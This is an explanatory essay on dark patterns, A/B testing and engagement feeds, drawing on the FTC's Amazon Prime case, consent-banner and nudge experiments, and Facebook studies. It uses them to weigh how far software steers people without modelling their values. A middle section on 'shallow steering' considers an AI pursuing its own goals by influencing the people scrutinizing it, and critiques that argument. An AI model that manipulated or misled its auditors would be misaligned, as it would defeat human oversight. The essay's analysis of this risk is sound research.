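# Dark patterns and engagement-optimized feeds as evidence that people can be steered without a model of their values

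## What are dark patterns and engagement feeds said to show about steering people?

Dark patterns are interface designs that confuse, pressure or obstruct people into choices they would not otherwise make. Engagement-optimized feeds are social media feeds that software orders by predicting what each user will click, like, share or keep watching. Both appear to change what large numbers of people do without any information about what those people care about. Writers on AI safety have used feeds since at least 2017 as an early case of software steering people. It is still an open question how much this case reveals about more capable AI systems, and about people who are deliberately checking such systems.

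### A subscription that was easier to start than to stop

Amazon Prime, the retailer's paid membership, is a well-documented example. In June 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces consumer protection law, sued Amazon over how customers joined and left. According to the FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023), joining took one or two clicks. During checkout, customers saw a page with a large orange button reading "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping", and pressing it enrolled them in a membership that renewed automatically at $14.99 a month. To decline, they had to click a much less conspicuous link.

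Cancelling Amazon Prime took at least six clicks, over four pages with fifteen options between them. The customer first had to find the membership page, open a menu and press "End Membership". This opened a page that listed the benefits the customer had used and asked whether to continue. The next page offered cheaper ways to stay, beside a warning icon. The last had five buttons, and only the fifth, "End Now", cancelled at once. Amazon called this process Iliad, after Homer's poem about a long war, and the FTC alleged that the company measured its success by the number of cancellations it prevented. Cancellations dropped by 14 percent after Amazon introduced the process, according to Vice's *FTC Sues Amazon Over Tricking Users Into Signing Up for Prime*, though other changes in the same period may explain part of the drop.

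Amazon rejected the charges, and a spokesperson told the magazine Reason (2025) that 96% of customers can cancel. The court ruled for the FTC on some points, including that Amazon collected billing information before disclosing important terms. It left for trial whether cancellation was "simple" and whether customers had given informed consent, as the law firm Goodwin explains in *FTC Settles With Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025). Amazon settled for $2.5 billion in September 2025, before a verdict and without admitting wrongdoing. Much of the account above therefore remains allegation, though a good deal of it rests on Amazon's own documents.

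The designers of these screens needed to know several things about how customers behave. Shoppers making a purchase press the big button and overlook the small link. Some people who set out to cancel give up when they have to confirm again. According to the FTC, an internal Amazon working group found that customers abandoned Iliad partway through because they wrongly believed they had finished. None of this depends on whether the customer cares about thrift, films or fast delivery. The screens would work just as well on someone who disliked the company, as long as that person clicked in the usual places.

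### The vocabulary

The designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010 for a website that publicly criticized such interfaces by name. The other terms come mostly from the business of running websites.

In an *A/B test*, experimenters show randomly chosen users different versions of something and keep the version that scores better on a chosen measure. They don't need a theory of why it wins. A shop might show half its visitors a green button and half an orange one, and keep whichever sells more. Amazon ran trials of this general kind on Prime. In 2018 a team tried clearer wording on a small segment of US customers, with "Start your 30-day FREE trial" on the button and a plain "No Thanks" on the link. The FTC counted four attempts at greater clarity between 2018 and 2021, and alleged that each time subscriptions fell and the company's leaders had the changes undone.

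A *recommender* is a system that selects and orders items for each user, such as the posts in a feed or the next song on a streaming service. Most large recommenders rely heavily on *engagement*, meaning recorded behavior such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. Forty seconds of viewing time are recorded the same way whether the viewer enjoyed the video or was appalled by it.

A *reaction model* predicts only how a person will respond to an item or screen in a given situation. It estimates *P*(reaction | person's history, item, situation), such as a 12% chance that a certain user, on a phone late at night, will click a certain headline.

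A *representation of values* is information inside a system about what a person cares about or would endorse on reflection, which the system uses to choose its outputs. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) uses a definition of values from earlier work on design: "what a person or group of people consider important in life". A feed would have such a representation if it stored the fact that a user wants to spend less time online and stopped after ten posts because of it. A survey answer stored in a database does not count if no part of the ranking software reads it, because the system is not using it to choose outputs.

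### Predicting, understanding and caring

It is easy to run together the ability to predict what a person will do, a representation of what the person values, and a motive to serve those values. Stray and colleagues raise a hard case that pulls them apart. Suppose a recommender can infer that a user has an eating disorder, and the user asks for dieting videos. A reaction model predicts that the user will watch them. A system with a representation of the user's values might also hold the information that this person wants to recover. Whether it then withholds the videos depends on what the system aims at, and more information about the user does not settle that. (Whether it *should* withhold them is a further question, since the user did ask.)

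A confidence trickster understands people and predicts them very well but does not care about them. The Prime case is somewhat similar, if the FTC's account is right. Amazon surveyed people who cancelled, and one of the recorded reasons was "I did not mean to sign up for Amazon Prime". In July 2020, an employee wrote to a vice-president that an unexplained $12.99 charge "could mean grocery money for a family". So people inside the company had a fair idea of what customers wanted and why it mattered to them. Two divisions had seen the same findings, but each responded in line with how Amazon judged its work. The division that ran Prime was judged on subscriber numbers and opposed changes that would reduce them, while a design division judged partly on removing customer frustrations favored the changes.

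In software, the measure that a system maximizes serves as its motive. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, point out that standard engagement measures neither reward nor penalize changes in the user. A recommender could completely replace a person's preferences and still score well as long as the person stayed engaged.

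A machine could also care about people's preferences, in the thin sense relevant here, before it had learned much about them. *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (Quanta Magazine, 2020) describes a proposal by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, to build machines whose only goal is to satisfy human preferences and which start out uncertain what those preferences are.

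### How feeds became an example in AI safety

*Unknowable Manipulators* (Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter, January 2017) is an early use of the example, though perhaps not the first. It argued that a sufficiently sophisticated algorithm for choosing posts could learn to manipulate users. The reasons it gave included the quantity of user data, learning methods that produce powerful strategies nobody can interpret, and constant feedback on how users respond in the short and long term. It also described social networks as "accurately gauging" their users' preferences, which is hard to reconcile with later uses of the example that emphasize how limited a feed's model of its users is.

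Russell gave the example its best-known form in *Human Compatible* (2019). He considers algorithms that maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items presented. He says the solution is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to show people what they already like. People with extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click, so the algorithm gets more clicks by making users' views more extreme. Russell lists the consequences as the resurgence of fascism, the dissolution of the social contract under the world's democracies, and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO.

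As a hypothetical example, suppose a moderate reader clicks on 30 of every 100 items in a mixed feed. A partisan feed would get only 20 clicks from the first 100 items, but by then it would have turned the reader into a partisan who clicks on 60 of every 100. An algorithm that maximizes only the next click would choose the mixed feed, while one that maximizes total clicks over 300 items would choose the partisan feed, which gets 140 clicks instead of 90. The algorithm doesn't need any information about politics or about what becoming a partisan does to a person.

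Whether the effect occurs depends heavily on the kind of algorithm, as Russell concedes in an endnote. Simple supervised learning, which fits a model to past behavior, may not have the effect unless a company combines it with A/B testing. A long enough test can select whichever version happens to make users click more over time, even if nobody designed it to do that. Russell writes that bandit algorithms and reinforcement learning, which adjust their choices according to the rewards those choices bring, will have the effect if they track the user's state, either explicitly or through the history of interactions.

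That is the passage's only note, and it concerns algorithms. Russell cites no measurement of changed preferences there. A 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, addressed this lack of evidence. Its author accepted that a sophisticated enough system would behave as Russell describes, but doubted that any already did. Making people more predictable is hard, the author argued, and the gain from it would be negligible next to random noise and the much larger gain from showing people things they already want to click. The author also distinguished changed preferences from new information. Someone who discovers a video channel and then watches all of it has become more predictable without wanting anything different.

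This objection seems right about the 2019 passage. Extreme political posts may draw many clicks immediately, so a feed full of them fits the ordinary explanation as well as Russell's. Russell's later work is also more careful. He co-wrote the paper by Carroll and colleagues, which shows the incentive at work in simulated users and states that the degree of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured". His public claims remained bold, though. According to Computing's *Social media*, he held in the BBC's 2021 Reith Lectures that feed algorithms were already more successful than any dictator in history at changing what people take in.

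*Human Compatible* also addresses what a system has to know to steer people. Russell writes that the algorithms that optimize click-through have no capacity to reason about human behavior and "do not even know in any meaningful sense that humans exist". He then says that machines with a much greater understanding of human psychology, beliefs and motivations should find it relatively easy to guide people wherever the machines' objectives require. He later adds that a machine whose picture of how people decide keeps improving will foresee whatever they try against it and "defeat our every move". Russell therefore reasons that if crude algorithms can influence people without understanding them, algorithms that do understand them will have far more influence.

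### The argument from shallow steering

A different lesson can start from the same example. Discussions of AI risk often assume that an AI pursuing its own goals among humans would need a good understanding of human values, because it would have to predict people and influence them. The assumption offers some comfort, since people ought to be able to catch a system that lacks such understanding when it tries to manipulate them and gets them wrong. Commercial systems, however, seem to influence people with much less. They seem to practice *shallow steering*, which means changing people's behavior by means of reaction models or trial and error, without a representation of their values. Influence may then require less knowledge of values than the assumption supposes. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

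1. Dark patterns, A/B-tested pages and engagement-ranked feeds change what people do, on a large scale.
2. These systems have no representation of their users' values. *(This premise carries weight.)*
3. So shallow steering works, at least on the people who use these systems.
4. What works on inattentive users also works on people engaged in *deliberate scrutiny*, who know they may be misled and are trying to find out. *(This premise carries weight.)*
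5. An AI pursuing its own goals would have to influence people who are scrutinizing it.
6. So such an AI could succeed with less knowledge of human values than the common assumption supposes.

Few people would deny the first premise outright, though the size of the effects matters and varies widely. The second is harder to assess because the answer depends on what counts as part of the system. The Prime checkout page contained nothing about what a customer values, but the company had exit surveys, complaint records and employees who understood what an unwanted charge means to a family short of money. If that knowledge shaped the design, the example no longer shows influence without knowledge of values. Reaction models raise a similar doubt, since a model trained on enough of a person's behavior may learn a good deal about what that person cares about, even if nothing in the model is recognizably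 labeled that way.

Even if the second premise holds, an argument from dark patterns could show at most that an AI needs little knowledge of human *values* to steer people. Dark patterns still rely on knowledge about people, such as the fact that they overlook small links or tire of confirming the same decision. An AI might therefore still need a detailed model of attention, habit and suspicion, which may be no easier to build than a model of values.

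The first three premises do not support the fourth. A Prime customer was trying to buy something else, looked at the page for a few seconds and stood to lose $14.99 a month. Someone auditing an AI system has time and a reason to be suspicious, and can ask a colleague to look again, so a hurried shopper's habits may be a poor guide to what the auditor will miss.

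## How far do dark patterns change what people choose?

Controlled experiments are better evidence of how far dark patterns change choices than the Prime case, because they include a comparison group of similar people who choose on a plain screen. The measured effects range from almost nothing to more than 40 percentage points, depending largely on whether a design makes an option harder to reach or only changes how it looks.

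### Six types and the habits they exploit

*Preselection* means that the company fills in the answer it wants before the user does anything, for example by ticking a box that permits tracking. People tend to leave settings as they find them, which psychologists call status quo bias. *Obstruction* makes one option take more effort than necessary, usually by adding extra clicks, and some people give up on a small goal once it takes a little more work. *Visual interference* gives one option a brighter color or a better position, which draws attention to it. *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2021) counts these among the most common dark patterns and argues that all of them work mainly on quick, automatic judgment.

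*Trick wording* works because people skim. A box labeled "Untick this if you would prefer not to stop receiving emails" will get the wrong answer from many people who would have understood a plain question. *Hidden information* means putting a fact that matters to the decision, such as the price after a free trial, where few people look. People mostly decide based on what is in front of them and seldom search for what is missing.

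*Nagging* means repeating a request until the user gives in. Suppose someone has a 90% chance of refusing each time an app asks for their location. If each answer is independent of the last, the chance that they refuse ten times in a row is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. One "yes" is enough, so the app will probably get their location even though their opinion of the request never changes.

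### An identity-theft plan that people had not asked for

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, provided the first public evidence of how strongly these designs affect consumers. They recruited a representative sample of American consumers for what appeared to be a survey about privacy. At the end, participants read that they now had an identity-theft protection plan, free for six months and then either $2.99 or $8.99 a month. The plan was fictitious, but participants did not know that when they chose whether to keep it.

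The researchers randomly varied what participants had to do to refuse. The control group saw two plain buttons, "Accept" and "Decline". In the mild version, the screen recommended accepting, and the only alternative was a button for "other options". Anyone who pressed it had to select a statement that they did not want to protect their data, and then give a reason. The aggressive version added pages of information about identity theft, with a timer that kept people from moving on at once. Finally, participants had to confirm that they wanted to decline by choosing between "No, cancel" and "Yes". Someone in a hurry to cancel the plan could easily keep it by pressing "No, cancel".

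In the control group, 11% accepted the plan, compared with 26% in the mild group and 42% in the aggressive group. Some people abandoned the survey partway through, particularly in the aggressive group. Counting them as refusals gives acceptance rates of 11%, 25% and 37%, which is probably the fairer comparison because quitting the survey is one way to refuse the plan.

These are large effects, but most people still refused. Out of every 100 participants, about 89 would have declined on the plain screen. The aggressive version changed the outcome for 26 to 31 of those 89, or about a third. The rest, who had not been told to expect a trick, still declined despite the timers, loaded statements and confusing question.

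When the researchers used dark patterns, tripling the price of the plan did not change how many people accepted it. This suggests that these people were not weighing the cost against the benefit, although the six free months may explain part of the result, since some participants could have planned to cancel before paying anything. Price also made no difference in a second experiment.

The second experiment tested the patterns separately. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction were the most effective. Loaded language and messages saying that many other people had accepted worked moderately well. Pressure to act immediately did not increase acceptance. The strongest designs made refusing hard to notice or carry out, while attempts to persuade people had less effect.

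Less educated participants were significantly more likely than well-educated ones to give in to the mild version. Unlike the mild version, the aggressive one made many people angry. Luguri and Strahilevitz conclude that mild dark patterns are probably more profitable, since a company can use them to more than double its sign-ups without angering its customers. They also see a particularly strong case for regulating the mild ones.

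One weakness of the experiment is that few real purchases resemble it. Graßl and colleagues object that results from people who have just learned that they were automatically enrolled do not generalize easily. Participants also did not have to enter a card number, and they were in the middle of a survey they presumably wanted to finish. Both would make it easier to accept than it is in a shop.

### Cookie banners in ordinary browsing

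Cookies are small files that websites store in a visitor's browser, often to track what the visitor does, and many sites ask permission through a banner. For *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) paid American Chrome users to install an extension that replaced each site's own banner with one of six designs, chosen at random for each person and site. The extension passed the person's choice on to the site where it could, so the choice had real consequences. The 563 people in the final sample first visited 20 assigned websites and then browsed as usual for a week.

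On the baseline banner, "accept all", "reject all" and "settings" were equally easy to press. The other designs moved an option behind the settings button, changed the order of the options, or grayed some of them out. The table gives the results for the week of ordinary browsing. The first row shows how often people made each choice on the baseline banner, and the other rows show the change from those rates in percentage points.

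| Banner | Accept all | Reject all | Close without choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 61% | 14% | 22% |
| "Reject all" hidden behind settings | +5.4 | −9.4 | +1.9* |
| "Accept all" moved to the top | +3.8 | −0.1* | −4.1 |
| "Accept all" at the top, other options gray | +3.1 | −1.6* | −2.0 |
| "Accept all" hidden behind settings | −42.7 | +8.6 | +30.2 |

*Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

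Hiding "reject all" behind an extra click cut rejections from 14% to about 5%. Changing only the look or order of the options barely affected rejections but raised acceptance by three or four percentage points, mostly among people who would otherwise have closed the banner. So these visual changes influenced people who had no strong view or weren't paying attention, while the extra click also deterred people who would have refused.

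Hiding the "reject all" button led to more tracking than the "accept all" numbers show. Closing a banner usually counts as consent on American websites, but 52% of participants believed it meant rejecting cookies. When "reject all" is hidden, counting people who closed the banner along with those who accepted raises the share open to full tracking from 83% to about 90%.

Hiding "accept all" had by far the largest effect, though a company that wants data would not do it. Acceptance fell from 61% to 18%, and most of the people who would have accepted closed the banner instead. Hiding a button therefore steers people away from either choice, regardless of what they want. What they want still limits the size of the effect, because hiding a button can only stop those who would have pressed it. Many people would have pressed "accept all" and few would have pressed "reject all", so hiding "accept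 all" changed far more people's choices.

That limit also explains a null result from Graßl and colleagues, who showed 228 people eight invented news sites, supposedly to collect first impressions of their design. Each site had a consent request with a different combination of preselection, color and obstruction. Most participants agreed to every request regardless, so there was hardly anyone left for the dark patterns to sway. The researchers then ran a second experiment with 255 people in which the designs favored refusal, and preselection and obstruction had clear effects. In both experiments, people reported *more* control over their data when the design made one option harder to reach. If that holds more widely, users' sense of control is a poor guide to whether a design has steered them.

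In the cookie study, hiding "reject all" had nearly the same proportional effect in ordinary browsing as in an artificial setting. The same people saw the same banners on assigned sites and on sites they chose themselves. Hiding the option lowered rejections by 17.8 percentage points on the assigned sites, from 24%, and by 9.4 points in ordinary browsing. These are declines of 74% and about 67%. The drop in points was smaller in ordinary browsing mostly because fewer people rejected cookies there to begin with.

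The participants may be unusually relaxed about privacy, since they let researchers install tracking software. A newer version of the paper, Lin (2026), in *Designing Consent*, has the same main effects and adds a survey that addresses this concern. The original participants, a separate American sample and a European sample reported similar attitudes to privacy and similar preferences about banners. Because the survey covers only what people say they want, it does not show that Europeans, who see many more of these banners, would respond to them in the same way.

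It is also unclear how many people end up with something they didn't want. In slides for an FTC conference, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2026) estimate that 45% of users strongly prefer to accept cookies, 18% strongly prefer to reject them, and 37% decide site by site. For the largest group, a banner that favors acceptance does no harm beyond the time it takes. The economist Ginger Zhe Jin (2026), who discussed the paper at the conference, was surprised that so many people accepted cookies on the plain baseline banner, and wondered whether they feared that a site would work badly if they refused. If so, even their choices on that banner don't reliably show what they value.

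The stakes were also small. People spent about seven seconds on the baseline banner in ordinary browsing. The 2025 paper estimates that banning manipulative designs and treating a closed banner as acceptance would together be worth only about 60 cents a week to the average user.

### What happens when the next episode starts by itself

Netflix turns on autoplay for everyone, so viewers face the same default after each episode: the next one begins in five seconds unless they intervene. They can turn autoplay off only in their account settings, through a web browser.

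*An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) randomly assigned half of 76 regular viewers in the United States to turn autoplay off for 10 to 17 days, then compared each group's viewing records with its records from the previous six months. Participants had previously watched about 50 minutes a day, in sessions of about 56 minutes. Turning autoplay off reduced viewing by 21 minutes a day and shortened the average session by nearly 18 minutes. The pause between episodes grew by only 24 seconds.

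The 21 minutes is a difference between the groups, not a fall in daily viewing. Both groups watched more than before, perhaps because the study had made them think about Netflix, but the group without autoplay increased its viewing by less. The records also don't show whether anyone was watching. Several participants used Netflix to fall asleep, and autoplay keeps playing episodes after the viewer is asleep, so some of the extra minutes may not reflect anyone's choice.

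It is debatable whether autoplay is a dark pattern. Before the experiment, 62% of participants disagreed that they liked content to play automatically, although all of them had the feature on. Yet 95% felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix. Afterwards, about half of those who had turned autoplay off planned to turn it back on, mostly because it was convenient, and about a third planned to leave it off. One of them had started counting episodes because each required reaching for the remote. Autoplay seems to have removed that viewer's chance to decide whether to keep watching, while others had already decided and liked the convenience.

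### How common are these designs?

In 2019 Arunesh Mathur and colleagues published *Dark Patterns at Scale*, the best-known early count of dark patterns. They used software to search about 11,000 shopping websites and found dark patterns on roughly 11% of them. The software looked for suspicious text on product, cart and checkout pages, so it would have missed obstacles that customers meet only when they try to cancel.

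More recent counts are far higher. In early 2024, according to the FTC, officials from 26 countries examined 642 websites and apps that sold subscriptions. Nearly 76% used at least one possible dark pattern, and nearly 67% used several. In the same week, privacy regulators reviewed more than 1,000 websites and apps to see how hard it was to protect one's data or find privacy information. They found at least one dark pattern on about 97% of them, according to the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth in *FTC and Consumer Protection Networks Review Use of Dark Patterns*. Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, gives examples in *GPEN sweep finds majority of websites and mobile apps use deceptive design* (2024), including extra steps to delete an account and repeated prompts intended to wear people down.

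The 11% and 97% figures, five years apart, are not comparable because the regulators examined different kinds of sites, used broader definitions and had people click through the pages. They also counted a site with one slightly brighter button the same as a site that made cancellation nearly impossible. A change of color had little effect in the cookie experiment, so a count of sites with "at least one" pattern is weak evidence of how much those sites change behavior.

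*On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026) describes an AI agent that went through the process of requesting one's own data from hundreds of data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information. Structural barriers, a form of obstruction, were the most common dark pattern. The agent was usually right when it reported a pattern but missed many, so the true rates are probably higher than its estimates.

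This evidence suggests that companies rely heavily on the kind of design that works best in experiments. Luguri and Strahilevitz presume that they do so because they have learned from their own secret A/B tests which designs make the most money.

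## What does A/B testing add, and how large are its effects?

A/B testing can lead a company to a dark pattern that nobody there planned. For example, a designer might shrink the "decline" link to tidy up a page, and the company might keep the change because sign-ups rose. Most effects in very large tests are small, much smaller than those Luguri and Strahilevitz produced by making an identity-theft protection plan hard to refuse. These small effects matter mainly because companies can apply a winning version to millions of people.

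### A search that needs no theory

The best public record of such testing comes from Upworthy, an American website founded in 2012 that became famous for its click-bait headlines. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021), in *The Upworthy Research Archive*, published all 32,487 A/B tests that the site ran between January 2013 and April 2015. For each article, the procedure went roughly like this:

1. Writers and editors proposed several versions of the headline and image.
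2. The website's software showed each visitor one version, chosen at random.
3. The software counted how many visitors saw each version and how many clicked on it.
4. Editors watched the counts, stopped the test when they thought they had seen enough, and usually published the version with the highest click rate.
5. If no version did well enough, they wrote new ones and tested again.

Because the second step chooses at random who sees which headline, the groups are similar on average in age, politics and everything else. If one group clicks much more than another, the headline is almost certainly the reason.

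None of the five steps requires an explanation of why a headline wins. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) reports one test of headlines for the same story. A headline that asked readers to imagine being raped at work and silenced by their boss had a click rate of 0.92%, while one that asked people who support the troops to give up 12 minutes had a rate of 0.21%. An editor could publish the first without knowing whether readers had clicked out of sympathy, anger or curiosity.

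Years after the tests had ended, Robertson's team looked for a general pattern in 12,448 of them. In a headline of average length, each negative word, such as "wrong" or "awful", raised the click rate by 2.3% in relative terms, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. The average click rate was 1.39%, so one negative word would raise it to about 1.42%, or three more clicks for every 10,000 viewers. The headlines that Upworthy tested contained slightly more positive words than negative ones, which suggests that its editors had not noticed this pattern or chose not to follow it, though they could still use the tests to pick the best headline for each article.

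Matias (2024) reported that 22% of the tests in the archive may not have assigned visitors properly, probably because a cache on the website served one version to everybody for a while and then switched to the next. Robertson and colleagues got nearly identical results when they excluded those tests, so the problem doesn't seem to affect their finding.

Trial and error is useful partly because web designers often guess wrong. Pasula, Dramiga and colleagues (2026) collected 318 completed tests from more than 40 commercial websites in *Squoosh Bench*. The new version won 137 of them (43%), the original won 113, and 68 were inconclusive. Somebody presumably thought each new version was worth trying, yet more than a third did worse than the original. The success rate may not be typical, because the researchers selected the tests from a larger collection and dropped any that had lasted 21 days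 or less.

They also trained a reaction model on records of how people browse and, in place of a live experiment, had it simulate 1,000 shoppers on each version of a page. It predicted 84% of the outcomes, compared with 62% for the best general-purpose language model they tried. It is unclear how well their model would do on unfamiliar websites, since some of the test sites may also have been in its training data.

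People still have to propose the versions that an A/B test compares, and they can draw on what they know about their audience when they do. People also choose what the test measures. Upworthy used A/B tests to maximize clicks, while Luguri and Strahilevitz propose that regulators use the same kind of test to identify designs manipulative enough to be unlawful.

### How many people a test needs

Suppose 10% of visitors sign up on a company's current page, and the company wants to know whether a new page raises this to 11%. By convention, it accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. (Statisticians call the second figure the test's power.) The number of visitors it needs for each page is approximately

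*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two sign-up rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. With rates of 0.10 and 0.11, the answer is about 14,700 visitors for each page. Because the formula squares the difference between the rates, a difference half as large takes about four times as many people. Detecting a rise from 10% to 10.5% would take about 58,000 per page.

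By this standard, Upworthy's tests were far too small. Each version had about 3,600 viewers on average, so a headline had to do roughly 60% better than a typical rival for a test to detect the difference reliably. Detecting the effect of a single negative word would have taken about two million viewers per version, and researchers could see it only by combining thousands of tests. According to Matias and colleagues, Upworthy's staff did no power calculations, and many of their winners were probably lucky. This does a publisher little harm, because if two headlines are about equally good, it hardly matters which one it picks.

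A conventional test also shows half the visitors the worse page until the test ends. In the example, 14,700 people see the old page, and the company loses about 147 sign-ups as a result. A *bandit algorithm*, named after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits, reduces this loss by sending more visitors to whichever version is performing better.

One common method is Thompson sampling. For each version, the software keeps a range of click rates that are plausible given the results so far. When a new visitor arrives, it draws a random value from each range and shows the version with the highest draw. If version A gets 10 clicks from its first 100 viewers and version B gets 15, the next visitor has about an 85% chance of seeing B. Version A still gets some visitors, in case its slow start was bad luck. If the click rates are still 10% and 15% after 1,000 viewers each, nearly everyone sees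 B. The company can add new versions at any time, and nobody has to decide when to stop.

Websites can use A/B testing this way because they have many visitors, clicks are easy to count and a bad headline does little harm. Advertisers on Meta's platforms are in a similar position, and *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025) draws on 181,890 of their A/B tests. Someone could not use this kind of trial and error if the first failed attempt would put the target on guard.

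Political campaigns were running experiments like these before Upworthy brought them to online media. They can also target messages, sending different ones to different groups, but this helps only if the groups respond differently. Suppose two advertisements each win over 2% of voters on average. If the first wins over 3% of young voters and 1% of old ones, and the second does the reverse, sending each to the right group raises the overall rate to 3%. To find out whether groups respond differently, the campaign has to run a large enough test within each one, so ten groups take about ten times as many people. Campaigns also get much poorer feedback than publishers do, because ballots are secret. Public records in many American states do show *whether* a person voted, and researchers used them to measure the effect of a message on Facebook.

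### Votes and moods on Facebook

On the day of the November 2010 US congressional elections, about 60 million American adults saw a reminder to vote at the top of their Facebook feed. It had an "I Voted" button and pictures of up to six friends who had already pressed it. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) compared these users with about 611,000 who saw the reminder without the pictures and 613,000 who saw no reminder. The researchers matched 6.3 million users to public voting records.

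The reminder with pictures raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points. The version without pictures had no measurable effect, so the friends' faces seem to have caused the increase. But both estimates are imprecise. The effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.72 points with pictures, and up to about half a point in either direction without them.

An effect of 0.39 points means about four extra voters per 1,000 people. The researchers multiplied 0.39% by the 6.3 million matched users, then divided by 0.4 because their records came from states with about 40% of the country's registered voters, which gave about 60,000 extra votes. They estimated that another 280,000 came from close friends of people who had seen the reminder. The total of 340,000 was 0.14% of the voting-age population.

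Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election and found an effect of 0.24 points after accounting for whether people had voted in 2010. Without that adjustment, the difference in turnout was 0.17 points and was not statistically significant. The effect was apparently smaller than in the first experiment, but the direct total rose to about 90,000 votes because Facebook had more users. Another 180,000 votes came through the influence of friends.

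In January 2012 Facebook also ran an experiment on its users' emotions, hiding some posts from the feeds of 689,003 people for a week (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014, *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*). One group saw fewer posts containing positive words, and another saw fewer containing negative words. Control groups had a similar share of their posts hidden at random.

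People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every 1,000 words they wrote, and slightly more negative words. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. The largest effect was *d* = 0.02, where *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If the measure follows a bell curve, about 50.8% of the affected group would fall below the control group's average, compared with 50% if hiding posts had no effect. The smallest effect was *d* = 0.001, which the researchers say would still have amounted to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook.

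It is less clear that anyone's mood changed. People may write fewer cheerful words in a gloomy feed because they are matching its tone. The researchers reply that imitation alone can't explain why hiding negative posts led people to write more positive words. That reply seems weak, because hiding negative posts makes the feed more cheerful, and people could be matching that tone too.

The users did not know they were in an experiment. Verma, the editor of the journal that published the study, later expressed concern in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook might not have fully followed the principles of informed consent and letting people opt out. Few people in ordinary A/B tests know they are in one either, so these results come from people who had no particular reason to be on guard.

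### Why published effects are often too large

Much of the evidence on how presentation affects choices comes from research on *nudges*. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing options or significantly changing prices. Typical examples are reminders, simpler letters and messages about what other people do. Dark patterns use some of the same methods, but usually to the user's disadvantage.

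*RCTs to scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compares nudge trials published in academic journals with 126 trials run by two "nudge units", teams that apply behavioral research to American government services. The journal studies reported an average increase of 8.7 percentage points in the desired behavior. The government trials, which covered 23 million people, averaged 1.4 points. The researchers had the results of every trial the units had run, including the failures.

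DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. In their working paper (2020), they report that the median journal study had only 484 people in each treatment group, compared with 10,006 in the government trials. A study with 484 people per group could reliably detect only effects of at least 6.3 points, and an estimate had to reach about 4.4 points to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 1.4 points and journals publish only significant increases, every published estimate from studies of that size will be at least three times the true effect, even if every researcher is honest.

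Some of the journal studies were also poorly done. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2022), in *Meaningless Means #2*, traced the three largest effects to a study of organic bananas in a Swedish supermarket. Telling shoppers that organic bananas cost no more than others appeared to triple the organic share of banana sales, from 25% to 76%, but the study compared sales with the previous week's instead of using a randomly chosen control group. DellaVigna and Linos agreed that dropping the problematic studies lowers the journal average to 6.4 points, which is still more than four times the government figure.

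Broader reviews reached similar conclusions. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, found that correcting for selective publication reduced the average effect of nudges from *d* = 0.43 to 0.04, or to 0.11 when they used only the most precise estimate from each study. Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*, combined 269 earlier reviews, including some of financial incentives, and found that correcting for publication bias reduced the average effect from 0.173 to 0.063.

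In *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) report a corrected average effect of zero for attempts to encourage climate-friendly behavior without incentives. This result depends on the method of correction. Without the methods that adjust for small studies reporting larger effects, the data were inconclusive about whether there was an average effect.

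These averages probably understate what a company can do with its own website. DellaVigna and Linos left out changes to default settings, which tend to have larger effects and which government teams could rarely make. A government agency that sends a reminder letter also can't control what the reader does next, whereas a company can put four more pages between a customer and the cancel button.

### Small averages and large totals

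The average nudge is also a poor guide to what A/B testing can achieve, because a company that tests many ideas tries to keep the best ones. Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) write in *Generalizability of Choice Architecture Interventions* that the same nudge can be highly effective in some conditions and ineffective in others. Testing is more useful when effects vary this much and are hard to predict.

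Kaiser and colleagues estimate an average effect of 0.063 and a standard deviation of 0.129 across very different kinds of interventions. If a company had 20 ideas whose true effects had the same average and spread, the best one would have an effect of roughly 0.30 on average, nearly five times that of a typical idea. The real gain from picking the best of 20 versions of one web page would be smaller, because the versions probably differ less and the company would sometimes pick the wrong winner.

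The gains can also compound. Ten successive improvements of 2% give a total gain of about 22% if the earlier ones last, but at Upworthy they may not have. Robertson and colleagues found that its later stories had considerably lower click rates and concluded that its style had worked best while it was new. Other publishers copied that style, and in 2016 Facebook changed its ranking software to show less of it.

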